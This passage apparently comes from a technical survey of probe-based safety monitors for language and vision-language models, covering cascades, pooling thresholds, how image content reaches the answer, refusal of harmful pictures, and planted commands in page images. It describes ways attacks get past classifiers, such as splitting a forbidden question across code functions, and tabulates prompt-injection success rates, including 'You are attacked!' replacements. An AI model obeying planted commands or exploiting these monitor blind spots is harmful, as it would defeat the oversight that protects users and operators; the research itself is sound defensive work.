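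In the same experiments, the ranking of pooling rules depended on the test data. When the harmless examples were ordinary chats, rolling attention scored 93.4 and the new method 96.0. On a harder set of permitted and forbidden biology conversations, rolling attention fell to 19.6 and the new method to 68.3. On the high-stakes data from McKenzie and colleagues, where conversations averaged only about 300 tokens, the new method was at most about one point better than the *Constitutional Classifiers++* loss and slightly behind the best rule. The new method still raised false alarms on long professional discussions full of technical terms and on questions about a video game in which the player spreads a virus.

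### Passing uncertain cases to a second model

A probe that raises too many false alarms can still be useful if a slower classifier checks them. In such a cascade, the average cost per input is

C = c_1 + f · c_2,

where c_1 is the cost of the probe, c_2 that of the second classifier and f the share of inputs sent on. Since c_1 is close to zero, sending on 5% of inputs costs about a twentieth as much as running the second classifier on everything.

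The cascade that Cunningham and colleagues tested treats inputs that score below the probe's threshold as harmless and sends the rest to a stronger classifier. Using a probe with a moving average cut compute more than tenfold without much loss in detection. The cascade sometimes did slightly better than the stronger classifier alone, because the probe filtered out some of that classifier's false alarms. But an attack that the probe misses never reaches the stronger classifier, so an attacker has to fool only the probe.

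Kramár and colleagues used two thresholds instead. The probe classifies an input when its score is very low or very high, and a prompted Gemini model classifies the cases in between. Sending 8% of inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone. They report that such a cascade can outperform Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. The error bars are wide, so the cost saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

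McKenzie and colleagues sent the inputs whose probe scores were closest to the median to a second classifier, then averaged the two scores. For some models this gave the same performance with a half to a third of the compute. However, half of their test conversations were high-stakes, so the median fell roughly between the high-stakes and low-stakes groups. In ordinary traffic, where almost everything is harmless, the median input is a typical harmless one. The researchers don't recommend this routing rule for real use.

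The system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* has the most evidence from real traffic. A probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores every exchange, and when its score passes a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange. The final score is

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier.

Combining the probe's score with a separate classifier's score helps because the two make different mistakes. In Anthropic's tests of an earlier version of the probe, its ranking of attacks differed more from a separate classifier's ranking than the rankings of two separate classifiers differed from each other.

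Anthropic ran the system on live traffic in December 2025 without letting it block anything. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the next stage, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%. The system used about a fortieth as much compute as running a single large classifier on every exchange. Testers made 198,000 attack attempts over roughly 1,700 hours and found one serious vulnerability. No attack got detailed answers to all eight forbidden test questions. These figures describe the whole system, so they don't show how much the pooling rule contributed.

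### Choosing a pooling rule

The choice of how to combine token scores depends on the length m of the shortest harmful passage the monitor must catch, the input length T, and the false-alarm rate f the operator can accept per input.

If the evidence usually fills a large part of the input, attention weighting and the mean are the first rules to compare. The mean is the safer choice when there are few training examples, since McKenzie and colleagues found that it did best on small training sets. If m is a small fraction of T, a rolling mean, rolling attention or a moving average is more suitable. The window should be as long as possible without exceeding m. A longer window reduces noise, but once the window length M exceeds m, the passage's score in a rolling mean falls to m/M of its original value.

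The threshold then has to reflect the input length. An input contains about T/M windows that don't overlap, so each can have a false-alarm rate of only about

f · M / T.

Suppose a coding assistant reads up to 100,000 tokens, the shortest request worth catching has about 20 tokens, and the second classifier can handle 5% of inputs. A 16-token window fits within that request, and to stay under the 5% limit on the longest inputs, the false alarm rate per window can be at most about eight in a million. For inputs of 1,000 tokens, the same limit allows a rate of eight in 10,000 per window. A single threshold will therefore be too strict for short inputs or too loose for long ones, so separate thresholds for different ranges of length make sense.

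The formula gives only a starting point, because neighbouring windows aren't independent. The operator should measure the actual false-alarm rate on full-length harmless inputs, including expert discussions that use the same vocabulary as attacks. This takes far less compute than training on long inputs, but confirming a low rate takes many examples. If a monitor raises no alarms on n harmless inputs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence), so showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 inputs with no alarms. If the second classifier checks every alarm, the first stage can have a much higher false-alarm rate, which takes fewer examples to measure.

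Some attacks contain no harmful passage that a windowed score could detect. Testers got past Anthropic's earlier input classifier by splitting a forbidden question into fragments, placing each in a different function of a codebase, and telling the model to put them together. A probe might detect the assembled question in the activations near that instruction if the model has combined the fragments by then. Otherwise the harm may become detectable only when the model reconstructs the question in its reply, so the moving average has to continue through the reply.

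## Finding which tokens carry image content

Harmful content can also be in a picture. When a photo of a weapon is followed by "How do I build this?", the text contains no alarming word, so a monitor has to detect the weapon either at the picture's token positions or at later positions that have received the content through attention.

### How a picture becomes tokens

Most vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, have three parts. A vision encoder divides the image into square patches and computes a vector for each. An adapter converts these vectors to the size that the language model uses. The language model then processes them as image tokens, in a single sequence with the text tokens.

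*Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models* (Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig, 2026) describes two ways models turn pictures into tokens. LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, scales every picture to 336 by 336 pixels and turns it into a 24 × 24 grid of 576 image tokens. InternVL3.5 merges each 2 × 2 block of patch vectors, so a square of 448 by 448 pixels gives 256 tokens. It splits large pictures into several such squares and adds a smaller copy of the whole picture, so the same object can appear among the tokens more than once.

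In *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models* (Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), seven models received one view of each picture, and the number of image tokens ranged from a median of 70 in Qwen3.5-9B to 576 in LLaVA-1.5. One of the models, Gemma 4 12B, has no encoder. A single linear step turns the picture into 280 tokens, and the language model does all the remaining processing.

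A vision encoder has no causal mask, so an image token can contain content from anywhere in the picture before the language model's first layer. The language model does have a causal mask, so image tokens can't attend to a question that comes after the picture, as it usually does. If the picture shows a weapon, the image tokens have the same states whether the user asks "How do I build this?" or "Which museum owns this?", and a probe on them can detect the weapon but not what the user wants to do with it.

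This limit helps explain a result that could be taken as evidence against monitoring image tokens. In *Responses Fall Short of Understanding*, Kawasaki, Tanaka and Nishida (2026) trained linear probes on three models to predict the correct answer to yes/no questions such as "Is the background black?" Probes on the average image-token state mostly stayed near the 50% accuracy expected from guessing. Probes on the question tokens did well, and those on the last token usually did best. An image token can encode that the background is black without encoding whether the user asked about black or white. A probe that reads only image tokens could therefore hardly have done better than guessing, even if those tokens contain the colour. Kawasaki and colleagues add that averaging over all image tokens may have diluted local details.

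### Two routes from the picture to the answer

Information from the image can affect the first word of the model's answer only if it reaches the last input token. The last token can attend to the image tokens directly, or it can attend to question tokens that have already picked up information from the image.

Early studies disagreed about which route models use. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, found evidence that LLaVA-1.5 uses the direct route, in which the last token attends to the image tokens of the object being asked about. They asked questions such as "What is on the bed?" and used attention knockout to block the last token from attending to those image tokens and their immediate neighbours. The model kept 67% of its correct answers when this attention was blocked in every layer, and 82% when it was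 blocked only in the middle and later layers.

Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, found evidence for the text route in InternVL2-76B. They blocked parts of the model's attention while it described 80 pictures, then compared the objects it named with those in its normal descriptions, using an F1 score that penalises both missing and invented objects. When the blocking barely affected the descriptions, they scored about 0.8. When the generated words couldn't attend to the picture, the score was still 0.4, so the tokens of the prompt "describe the image" must have contained a rough summary of it. When the prompt tokens couldn't attend to the picture, the score fell to zero, even though the generated words still could.

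A knockout tests whether a model can work without a particular route. Salazar and colleagues relied mainly on patching to find out which route a model normally uses.

### Swapping states between two pictures

Salazar and colleagues paired images for which the same question had different answers. One image might show a circle and the other a star, with the question "What is the shape of the object in the image?" For pairs that the model answered correctly, they patched all the image tokens, all the question tokens or the last token.

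The model had to name an object (recognition), say where one object was relative to another (relations), or say where in the picture an object was (localization). Each task had a synthetic version, with coloured shapes on a white background, and a natural version, with mostly photographs. In the natural versions of the relations and localization tasks, the researchers mirrored the picture so that "left" became "right".

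In one experiment, they replaced the states of the question tokens in every layer and left the image tokens alone. The two groups of tokens then carried content from different pictures, so the answer showed which group the last token relied on. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-4B:

| Task | Pictures | Pairs | Answer follows image tokens | Answer follows question tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | synthetic | 200 | 100% | 0% |
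| Recognition | natural | 61 | 96.7% | 3.3% |
| Relations | synthetic | 200 | 2.0% | 98.0% |
| Relations | natural | 959 | 8.6% | 91.4% |
| Localization | synthetic | 200 | 100% | 0% |
| Localization | natural | 1,770 | 10.1% | 89.9% |

The model used the direct route for recognition and the text route for relations. For localization, the route depended on the pictures. Salazar and colleagues suggest this is because natural scenes contain other objects, so the model may first have to find the one in question. The 8B and 32B versions of Qwen3-VL showed the same pattern, though only 79.5% of the 8B model's answers about relations between synthetic shapes followed the question tokens.

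Patching one layer at a time showed where the content moved. For relations, patches worked at the image tokens in early layers, at the question tokens in middle layers, and at the last token in late layers. For recognition, patches at the image tokens kept working deep into the network, while patches at the question tokens had no effect at any layer.

InternVL3.5-4B behaved much like Qwen3-VL, though its question tokens had somewhat weaker effects. LLaVA-1.5-7B differed in one respect, using the text route for localization even with synthetic shapes. A developer therefore can't infer the route from the task alone.

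### How a list of answers changes the route

These results come from prompts that ended by asking for a one-word answer. When Salazar and colleagues instead listed the permitted answers, for example "circle, square, star, triangle", the model's accuracy hardly changed, but recognition shifted towards the text route. Patching the text tokens in middle layers then changed many answers. For relations and localization, the list did not change the main route. Rewording the question alone had no such effect on any task.

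Both prompts start with the same question, followed by the instruction about how to answer. The causal mask prevents the question's tokens from attending to that instruction, so their states are identical in both prompts. The shift caused by the list must therefore come from the added tokens, which may themselves encode the object's identity, or from a change in what the last token attends to. A monitor that reads only the question's tokens would give both prompts the same score, while a monitor at the last token might not.

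### Why blocking a route can mislead

Question tokens can contain an object's identity even when patching them doesn't affect recognition. Salazar and colleagues tested this by replacing the picture with random noise and inserting the question-token states from a run with the real picture. When they compared only the valid answers, the model ranked the right one highest for 82% of natural pictures and 100% of synthetic ones. The last token relied on the image tokens, however, whenever those held usable content.

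Knockouts on Qwen3-VL-4B gave a matching result. Blocking the last token from attending to the picture in all layers changed accuracy by −1.5 to +3.6 percentage points, even for recognition, which normally uses this route, because the model could fall back on the text route. Blocking the question tokens from attending to the picture reduced accuracy more on tasks where the model normally relied on them. On natural pictures, accuracy fell by 35 points for relations and 18 for localization, but only 3 for recognition.

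This resolves much of the conflict between the earlier studies. Neo and colleagues studied object naming, where patching also shows the direct route. Kaduri and colleagues showed that question tokens contain enough information for a rough description, which agrees with the noise experiment. Neither finding rules out the other route.

The fallback doesn't always compensate fully. LLaVA-1.5 lost a third of its correct answers in the test by Neo and colleagues, but only half a percentage point in the synthetic recognition task of Salazar and colleagues. In that task, blocking its question tokens from attending to the picture reduced accuracy from 100% to 24.5%, the same as without a picture, although patching had indicated that the model used the direct route. Perhaps question tokens that carry no information from the picture cause the last token to behave as if there were no picture. This might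 also explain the zero score that Kaduri and colleagues found.

Blocking the last token from attending to the question tokens lowered Qwen3-VL's score by at most 1.6 points, even for relations. Content may therefore also have passed through the template's marker tokens, which Salazar and colleagues neither patched nor blocked.

### The layer at which image tokens lose their effect

On the text route, changing the image tokens stops affecting the answer once the question tokens have taken up the image content. To find where this happens, Bhutani and colleagues gave models blurred, noisy or dark pictures that caused wrong answers, then replaced the image-token states at one layer with those from the clean picture. Replacing them at any layer up to a certain point corrected many of the answers, but most stayed wrong when the replacement came later.

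The layer differed between models, but changing the type of damage moved it by less than 1.5 layers in the main analysis. The question mattered more for Gemma 4, where the estimated layer was about four layers later on one benchmark than on another.

In the five models probed, answer-related content remained readable at layers after the replacement had stopped working. Neo and colleagues also found readable content at image tokens in late layers. They applied LLaVA-1.5's output step, which normally turns the last state into a word, to the state at each image token. At the best layer for each picture, on average about the 26th of 33, 24% of the tokens covering an object produced the object's name. The share was only 6.5% in Qwen2-VL-2B, but this method detects only the exact word, and a trained probe can use other evidence. A monitor can therefore read image tokens at layers where they no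 longer influence the answer.

For a probe at the last token, the layer at which image content moves to the text tokens matters more. Chowdhury, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026), in *From Patching to Pruning Visual Computation in Vision–Language Models*, replaced the updates computed for image tokens with fixed averages. This did little damage in many early and late layers but much more in the middle ones, roughly layers 14 to 21 in Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Much of the content probably moves to the text in those middle layers, so a last-token probe placed before them may be too early.

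In *How Vision Becomes Language*, Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026) estimated that at the final layer of two LLaVA models, about 82% of the information that predicts the answer is available only from the question tokens. This fits the text route, but the estimate may understate the image's share because they averaged all image tokens into one vector and then compressed it.

### When the reply stops depending on the picture

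The model can also attend to the picture while it writes. Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, blocked this access at different points in the replies of Qwen2.5-VL-32B. When the model gave only a final answer to a counting question, blocking the answer tokens had no measurable effect, as long as the question tokens could attend to the picture. When the model reasoned in writing first, blocking reduced accuracy. For synthetic pictures, a block that began after 32 tokens caused about two thirds as much loss of accuracy as a block from the start, and one that began after 64 tokens caused little. For photographs, the loss was already small when the block began after 32 tokens.

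The picture's influence depended on what the model had already written as well as how long it had been writing. Osaka and colleagues asked a model how many objects of a given colour were in one part of a synthetic scene. Before the model had written down the colours it needed, blocking the picture reduced accuracy, and replacing the picture's stored keys and values with those of a recoloured version moved answers towards the new count. Once the model had written enough of the colours, neither intervention had a measurable effect. They showed this only for one model and synthetic scenes, and a model may already have settled on its answer by the time it writes the colours.

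Earlier access to the picture still made a difference when the written text was the same. In one comparison, Osaka and colleagues fixed the first 64 tokens of the reply and blocked access to the picture from then on. Performance fell by 6 percentage points when the question tokens had been able to attend to the picture, and by 14 when they hadn't. The states computed for the question or the reply probably contained visual details that the words did not.

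Other experiments also find that the start of a reply depends most on the picture. *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports almost no loss when the model drops the image tokens after writing 200 tokens, but lower accuracy when it drops them early. *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?* (2026) tests removing them after a chosen layer instead, and finds that longer outputs such as captions are more sensitive to removal at an early layer than one-token answers are.

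A monitor must keep accounting for an image after the reply stops depending on it, because a later question may be about it too. In one test by Osaka and colleagues, the model said which quarter of a scene contained a yellow star and was then asked about the colours of other objects there, which its first answer had not mentioned. Similarly, a user could ask something harmless about a photo and later ask about the weapon in it. The image-token states don't change between the two questions, so the monitor can score them once and keep the result for as long as the image stays in the conversation.

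### Which image tokens to score

A model's ability to name an object in a picture depends mostly on the image tokens covering that object. Schaumlöffel and colleagues asked models to list the objects in a picture and replaced the tokens covering one object with an average image token. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, replacing these tokens, about 8% of the total, lowered the share of objects named correctly from 58% to 19%. Replacing as many random tokens lowered it only to 57%. In InternVL3.5-8B, replacing the object's tokens lowered the share from 83% to 33%. Replacing the neighbouring tokens as well lowered it further, to 11% in LLaVA and 24% in InternVL.

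Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, reached a seemingly different conclusion, that the most influential visual tokens often lie outside the object. They added noise to a picture and restored one token at a time inside the vision encoder. In CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text, the correlation between a token's influence and its overlap with the object was only 0.062. In six larger models, the average correlations were between −0.02 and 0.09.

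This evidence is weaker than it looks because of how overlap is measured. The measure takes the area shared by the patch and the object's bounding box and divides it by the total area they cover. A patch entirely inside a box 20 times its size therefore scores only 0.05. One of the paper's examples, a highly influential token with an overlap of 0.049, could lie entirely inside the object. Other influential tokens had no overlap, so some of the influence does come from outside the object. This is expected when an encoder mixes content between patches, and it is compatible with the removal experiments, which took out a whole object after the encoder had finished.

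A monitor should therefore score all image tokens, including those outside the region where an object detector finds something suspicious. Averaging the scores would dilute the signal from small objects, as it does for short passages in long texts. In removal tests by Neo and colleagues, objects covered an average of 12.6 of 576 tokens. Bhutani and colleagues also found that the relevant content was concentrated in few tokens. In four models with a vision encoder, restoring the 12 to 23 most important tokens had half the effect of restoring all of them, and it took four to fifteen times as many randomly chosen tokens to achieve the same effect.

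The rolling windows used for text don't suit images well. In LLaVA-1.5's grid, the token directly below another comes 24 positions later, so a window of 16 consecutive tokens covers only a thin strip. Averaging the scores over small squares, such as 3 × 3 tokens, and taking the highest average would make more sense, but a developer would need to compare this with other ways of combining the scores.

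### Reading positions for a monitor

Probing the question tokens for an object is risky. When Qwen3-VL was asked an open question, patching these tokens changed no recognition answers at any layer, so a probe there might not detect the object. The object may still be readable, since the noise experiment shows that its identity was usually present. But the model had to pick from at most 22 possible objects, and Salazar and colleagues trained no probes, so it is unclear how well a linear probe would work at these tokens.

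The image tokens and the last input token are a better pair to monitor. A probe on the image tokens gives the same score whatever the user writes after the picture, so an attacker can't lower that score by rewording the question. The last token can combine the picture with the request, which matters when a harmless picture becomes harmful only because of the request. But the last token may contain only the information needed to answer the question. If the user asks about the colour of a car, it might contain nothing about the weapon on the back seat.

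Because the prompt can change the route, a developer should test the last-token probe with several prompt formats. *How Multimodal LLMs Solve Image Tasks* (2025) offers a template: it trained last-token probes on pictures with one fixed question, then tested them without retraining on other pictures with reworded or negated questions. For a monitor, the formats should include an open question, a list of possible answers, a request for a description and a question about another part of the picture. The test should use the kind of harmful pictures the monitor is meant to catch, because the evidence on routes comes from ordinary objects and mostly one-word answers.

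Comparing the image-token scores across these formats is a way to check the software. For the same picture and preceding text, the scores should be identical apart from rounding. If they aren't, the monitor is probably reading the wrong positions. Prompts that put text before the picture need a separate test, because the image tokens can attend to that text and an attacker could use it to change their scores.

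## Monitoring harmful pictures and instructions shown as images

The experiments on image routes used coloured shapes and everyday objects, but a monitor has to catch pictures of dangerous things, such as a weapon or an injury, and pictures of text, such as a scanned page with a planted instruction.

Most of the evidence on harmful pictures concerns refusal. In several studies, harmful pictures triggered refusal less reliably than harmful text did. A monitor that measures refusal is therefore less reliable on pictures, but the harmful content may still be detectable in the model's activations.

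### Layers that separate harmful text but not harmful pictures

In *Security Tensors as a Cross-Modal Bridge*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) measured the cosine similarity between the last-token states of pairs of requests to Llama-3.2-11B-Vision. They averaged over 100 pairs of harmless requests and 100 mixed pairs, each with one harmless and one harmful request. With text requests, the mixed pairs became less similar than the harmless pairs from about layer 9, and the gap peaked near layer 20. When the picture was harmful and the question innocuous, they found no significant gap in layers 9 to 20. The model refused only 25% of harmful image requests.

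Cosine similarity can miss a difference that a linear probe would detect, because it depends on everything in the two states. Suppose each state has a shared part of length 10, a part of length 5 that is perpendicular to the matching part of any other request, and a component along one further direction that is +1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones. The similarity is (100 + 1)/126 = 0.80 for two harmless requests and (100 − 1)/126 = 0.79 for a mixed pair. A linear probe on that last direction would make no mistakes, although the two similarity curves would almost coincide.

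The second half of the same study suggests that the harm was detectable. Li, Yao and colleagues trained a fixed set of extra input vectors to make the model refuse harmful pictures. With these vectors, it refused 82% of harmful image requests and 0.5% of ordinary ones. The vectors were the same for every input, so the information about which pictures were harmful had to come from the input itself.

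Some of this result may have come from how the questions were worded, because the harmless test questions were from a different collection. When the researchers left out training examples that paired harmless pictures with questions phrased like the harmful ones, the model refused 91% of those examples. A probe could also learn to rely on the wording, so its training data needs such pairs too.

### Refusal signals that arrive late

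Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *HiddenDetect*, measured refusal more directly. They applied the model's output step to the last input token's state at each layer, which gives a score for every word in the vocabulary, and compared the result with a list of words such as "sorry", "illegal" and "harmful":

F(l) = cos( W h(l, T), r ),

where T is the last input position, W is the matrix that turns a state into word scores, and r is 1 for words on the list and 0 for all others.

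Direct harmful requests scored high. Jailbreaks scored lower, and their scores peaked at a later layer. The peak came even later when the jailbreak included a generated picture. Attacks with later peaks succeeded more often.

This delayed signal was still useful for detection. Jiang and colleagues added up the scores over the layers where a dozen examples had shown the clearest difference (layers 16 to 29 in LLaVA-1.6-7B). On three models, the AUROC was between 0.910 and 0.997 for one collection of image attacks and between 0.764 and 0.846 for another. In a separate test on the second collection, the selected layers gave an AUROC of 0.830, compared with 0.640 for all layers.

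These figures may overstate how well the method detects harm. The harmless examples came from a general benchmark of image questions, while many of the attack images showed a harmful phrase or an empty numbered list, so a detector could have relied on the format. Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) also note in *Reading Scene States* that the word list mixes refusal words with risk words, so the score isn't a probability of refusal. They found lower scores for some harmful scenes than for other image attacks.

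Other work finds the clearest separation in the middle layers. In *Self-Aware Safety Augmentation*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) plotted last-token states of MiniGPT-v2 and saw harmful and harmless image inputs separate around layer 15, then mix again in deeper layers. The model still often complied with the harmful inputs. The attention heads that mattered most for refusal were in earlier layers, so a monitor placed there could be too early to detect the harm.

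Fu, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models*, found the strongest separation at layer 17 of LLaVA-OneVision. Consistent with this, blocking layers 16 to 18 increased attack success the most. Both studies took their harmless examples from general benchmarks, so it is unclear how much of the separation came from style.

### The search for visual safety neurons

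In August 2026, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, searched ten vision-language models for single neurons that cause refusal. A neuron here is one number in the output of a layer's attention part or inside its feed-forward network, read at the last input token. The search had four steps:

1. Collect harmful inputs that the model refused and harmless inputs that it answered.
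2. Train probes to tell the two groups apart, and keep the roughly 2,000 neurons that differ most between them.
3. On harmful inputs, set each of these neurons to its average value on harmless inputs, and measure how much less likely the reply is to begin with a refusal. Keep the neuron only if its effect clearly exceeds that of 300 control neurons.
4. Hold the confirmed neurons at their harmless averages and repeat the search twice, to find backups that had little effect while the first ones were working.

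For text, the search found between 48 and 130 neurons per model. Holding these neurons at their average values on harmless inputs reduced refusals by 9 to 33 percentage points on similar requests and by 2 to 21 points on a different collection.

The visual search paired every picture with the same neutral question, which asked for the steps of the activity shown. It found between zero and nine neurons per model. These neurons had sizeable effects on similar pictures but little consistent effect on others.

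Step 1 makes this a search for the causes of refusal, not a test of whether a probe can detect a harmful picture. Gemma-4-31B refused 89% of the harmful pictures in a separate test with the same neutral question, but the search found no visual neurons in it. Unless the model also refuses that question for most harmless pictures, information about the harm must reach the last token, spread over many neurons. This spread doesn't prevent a linear probe from detecting the harm, because the probe can add up thousands of weak contributions.

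Li, Zhang and colleagues describe visual safety as diffuse rather than absent. Part of their evidence comes from removing the directions that best separate harmful from harmless states. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the effect on text refusals levelled off at about five directions, while the effect on picture refusals kept growing up to 50. But removing random directions also reduced refusals:

| Directions removed | Fall in picture refusals | Fall with random directions | Difference |
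|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 points | 5 points | 25 points |
| 5 | 33 points | 11 points | 22 points |
| 50 | 53 points | 25 points | 28 points |

After subtracting the random effect, one direction accounts for almost as much as 50 directions do. A simple probe might therefore capture much of the signal, at least in this model.

Holding the text neurons at their harmless averages also reduced refusals of harmful pictures with the neutral question by about 20 points on average, while doing the same to the visual neurons had no consistent effect. The models apparently refuse harmful pictures partly through mechanisms they learned for text, which pictures activate less reliably. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) supports this by showing that adding a direction derived from refused harmful text made two models more likely to refuse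 harmful image requests they had previously answered.

A monitor for pictures should therefore learn from labels that describe the picture rather than the model's reply. The neutral-question design is a good starting point because the question's wording can't reveal the label. But 82.5% of the harmful pictures in the search came from a single collection, and the harmless ones came from three others. A probe trained on them might learn to recognise the collection instead of the harm, so the harmless set should also include look-alikes such as pictures of kitchen knives, film stills and medical photos.

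Pictures of text need to be tested separately from other pictures. With the neutral question, the ten models refused 10% to 93% of harmful pictures, but 62% to 100% of images of written harmful requests. Once a model recognizes the words in an image, they seem to trigger refusal much as typed text does.

### The same command as text and as a page image

Planted instructions are harder to assess because the words can be harmless in themselves. Researchers have proposed turning untrusted documents into page images as a defence, since models follow instructions in images less often on average. Liu, Xu and colleagues tested this in *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (2026). They presented 191 documents both as text and as page images, with the same question about each document's content and the same planted command in both formats.

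The commands told the model to append a marker to its answer, put the marker and the answer in a set format, or replace the answer with "You are attacked!". The system prompt told the models to treat the document as untrusted. The table gives the attack success rate for text, then for images.

| Model | Append | Format | Replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.8% → 5.0% | 71.7% → 11.4% | 98.7% → 78.0% |
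| GPT-5-nano | 78.0% → 0.0% | 72.1% → 0.0% | 29.5% → 1.1% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 2.5% → 0.0% | 5.1% → 0.0% | 0.9% → 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 94.0% → 47.3% | 97.9% → 59.8% | 30.6% → 0.2% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 65.1% → 4.5% | 61.6% → 1.9% | 0.2% → 0.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 64.9% → 0.6% | 89.3% → 6.7% | 3.6% → 0.0% |

The images reduced attack success in every comparison, but Qwen still replaced its answer on most pages, and Gemini followed about half of the other commands. The protection was also fragile. Either enlarging the font from size 20 to 32 or widening the page from 704 to 1,280 pixels raised Qwen's rate of replaced answers by more than 25 points. When an attacker could try eight versions of the append command on each document, the difference between text and images for Qwen shrank from 37 points to 3.

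Many commands failed even though the model could read them. Gemini could transcribe more than 90% of the append and format commands in images and identify the requested operation, but in the same test it followed only 38% of the append commands and 58% of the format commands. Qwen followed the commands in 1% of the page images. When the researchers replaced the images with machine transcripts, Qwen followed the commands in 42% of them, even though the transcripts contained recognition errors. Both models followed the same commands on unchanged pages far more often when the user's message permitted the operation.

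With page images, a monitor may therefore raise more alarms about commands that the model would ignore than it does with text.

### Patching the states at the command

Liu, Xu and colleagues then examined Qwen3-VL-8B, which has 36 layers. They paired each document with a version in which a neutral description replaced the command. For the positions A that the command occupied, they computed

δ_A = h_A(command) − h_A(neutral)

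and either added this difference to the states in the neutral run or subtracted it from those in the command run. They used 60 documents to choose the layers and the other 131 to test them. Of the eight depths they screened, layers 5 and 11 (counting from zero) had the strongest effects. These are much earlier than the layers Wen and colleagues found at the last token. The handoff from a word's own position to later tokens would explain the difference.

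Adding the difference to a neutral run could make the model carry out each of the three operations, in both text and images. Adding a random change of the same size never did, and neither did adding the same difference at later positions. The effect was stronger in text than in images. In images, it was strongest for replacing the answer and weakest for appending a marker, which matches how often the model followed these commands without patching.

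Subtracting the difference from a command run stopped all three operations. The evidence is weaker for images, where random changes also stopped appending and formatting, so the subtraction may simply have disrupted the model.

### Blocking the command and blocking the page

If the model gets the command only from the tokens that show it, blocking attention to those tokens should stop the attack. Liu, Xu and colleagues tested this on 48 documents. They blocked every other position from attending to these tokens in all 36 layers, while the model processed the input and while it generated its answer. As controls, they blocked attention to an equal number of other tokens and, for images, to the entire page containing the command.

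| Blocked positions | Text, append | Text, format | Image, append | Image, format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.6% | 83.3% | 53.1% | 79.2% |
| As many other tokens | 93.8% | 86.5% | 49.0% | 80.2% |
| Command | 0.0% | 0.0% | 46.9% | 76.0% |
| Whole page with the command | – | – | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the command blocked, the text attacks never succeeded, but the image attacks succeeded almost as often as before. Only blocking the whole page stopped the image attacks.

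The explanation lies in the vision encoder, which mixes content between patches. For an image with patches p_1 to p_N, the starting vector of each image token depends on all of them:

h(0, t) = V_t( p_1, …, p_N ),

where V_t is the encoder's output for image token t. A token that covers a blank margin can therefore contain information about a sentence elsewhere on the page. Blocking attention in the language model comes too late to prevent this.

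In a further experiment, the researchers tested the explanation directly. They kept the command's tokens blocked and replaced the encoder's output for the rest of the page with output from a page whose pixels were identical outside the command's area. Any difference between the two outputs therefore had to come from the encoder's processing of that area. The researchers also replaced the image features that Qwen3-VL feeds into the language model at three additional points.

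The attacks stopped when the features came from a clean page. When they came from a page whose command named a different code, the model produced that code whenever it followed the command. The rest of the page therefore carried the instruction and its exact target before the language model's first layer.

Blocking all other positions from attending to a text command in every layer doesn't show whether those positions normally hold a copy of it. The block keeps the command's content from leaving its own positions, so the model must answer as if the command weren't there. Liu, Xu and colleagues conclude that other text positions hold no usable copy, but the block itself prevented them from getting one, and earlier knockout experiments found that later tokens can relay content. The result is therefore no reason to stop monitoring for text attacks at later tokens, where probes have detected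 them well.

### A readable code that didn't control the answer

In another test, each document contained two random codes, and the command was to use one of them. Probes on the command's tokens at layer 11 identified the right code in 100% of text runs and 98.4% of image runs. The same probes did no better than chance on neutral documents that contained both codes, so they were detecting more than which codes were present.

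The researchers then replaced the states at these tokens with states from a run in which the command named the other code. In text, the answer switched. At layer 17, 55% of the append runs produced the new code. When the researchers had patched in states from a run with the original code, about the same share (57%) had produced that code.

When instructions were shown as images, the model produced the original code in 59% of the format runs, with or without the new states, and never produced the new code. The append runs are weak evidence because the model rarely followed that command even with the original states.

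The blocking experiment explains this. The patch changed the code at the tokens that show the command, but the model could still get the original code from the rest of the page. Although the code was reliably readable at the command's tokens, the patched states there weren't causally effective for the choice of code.

A monitor can still use the readable copy, but an operator can't make a page safe by hiding the suspicious tokens from the language model. The operator has to erase the passage from the picture before the encoder processes it.

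### Scoring whole pages and training on both formats

Scoring all image tokens matters even more for pages of text than for pictures of objects, because the tokens outside a suspicious passage can carry the whole command. The experiments tested what the model could use from those outside tokens, but not how well a linear probe could detect the command in them. A developer should therefore compare probes on tokens inside and outside the passage before relying on either set.

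Because of this spread, even tokens above the command on a page image may contain information about it, so labelling them as harmless would train the probe to ignore a real signal. In a text document, tokens before the command can't contain it and can safely serve as harmless examples. For images, labelling the whole page is safer, and the harmless examples can come from renderings of the same page with a neutral description in place of the command. Since the encoder processes each page separately here, the monitor can score each page and keep the highest result.

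Training a probe only on text is risky because its training data then includes no image-token states. The best layer for images may also differ from the best layer for text. In *Where Vision Becomes Text*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) compared the states for photos containing text with those for copies with the text removed. They then deleted the main directions of this difference at one layer at a time and measured how much worse the model read. Reading worsened most when they did this at layer 18 of 36 in Qwen3-VL-4B, about a quarter of the way through Phi-4, and at layer 2 in InternVL3.5-4B.

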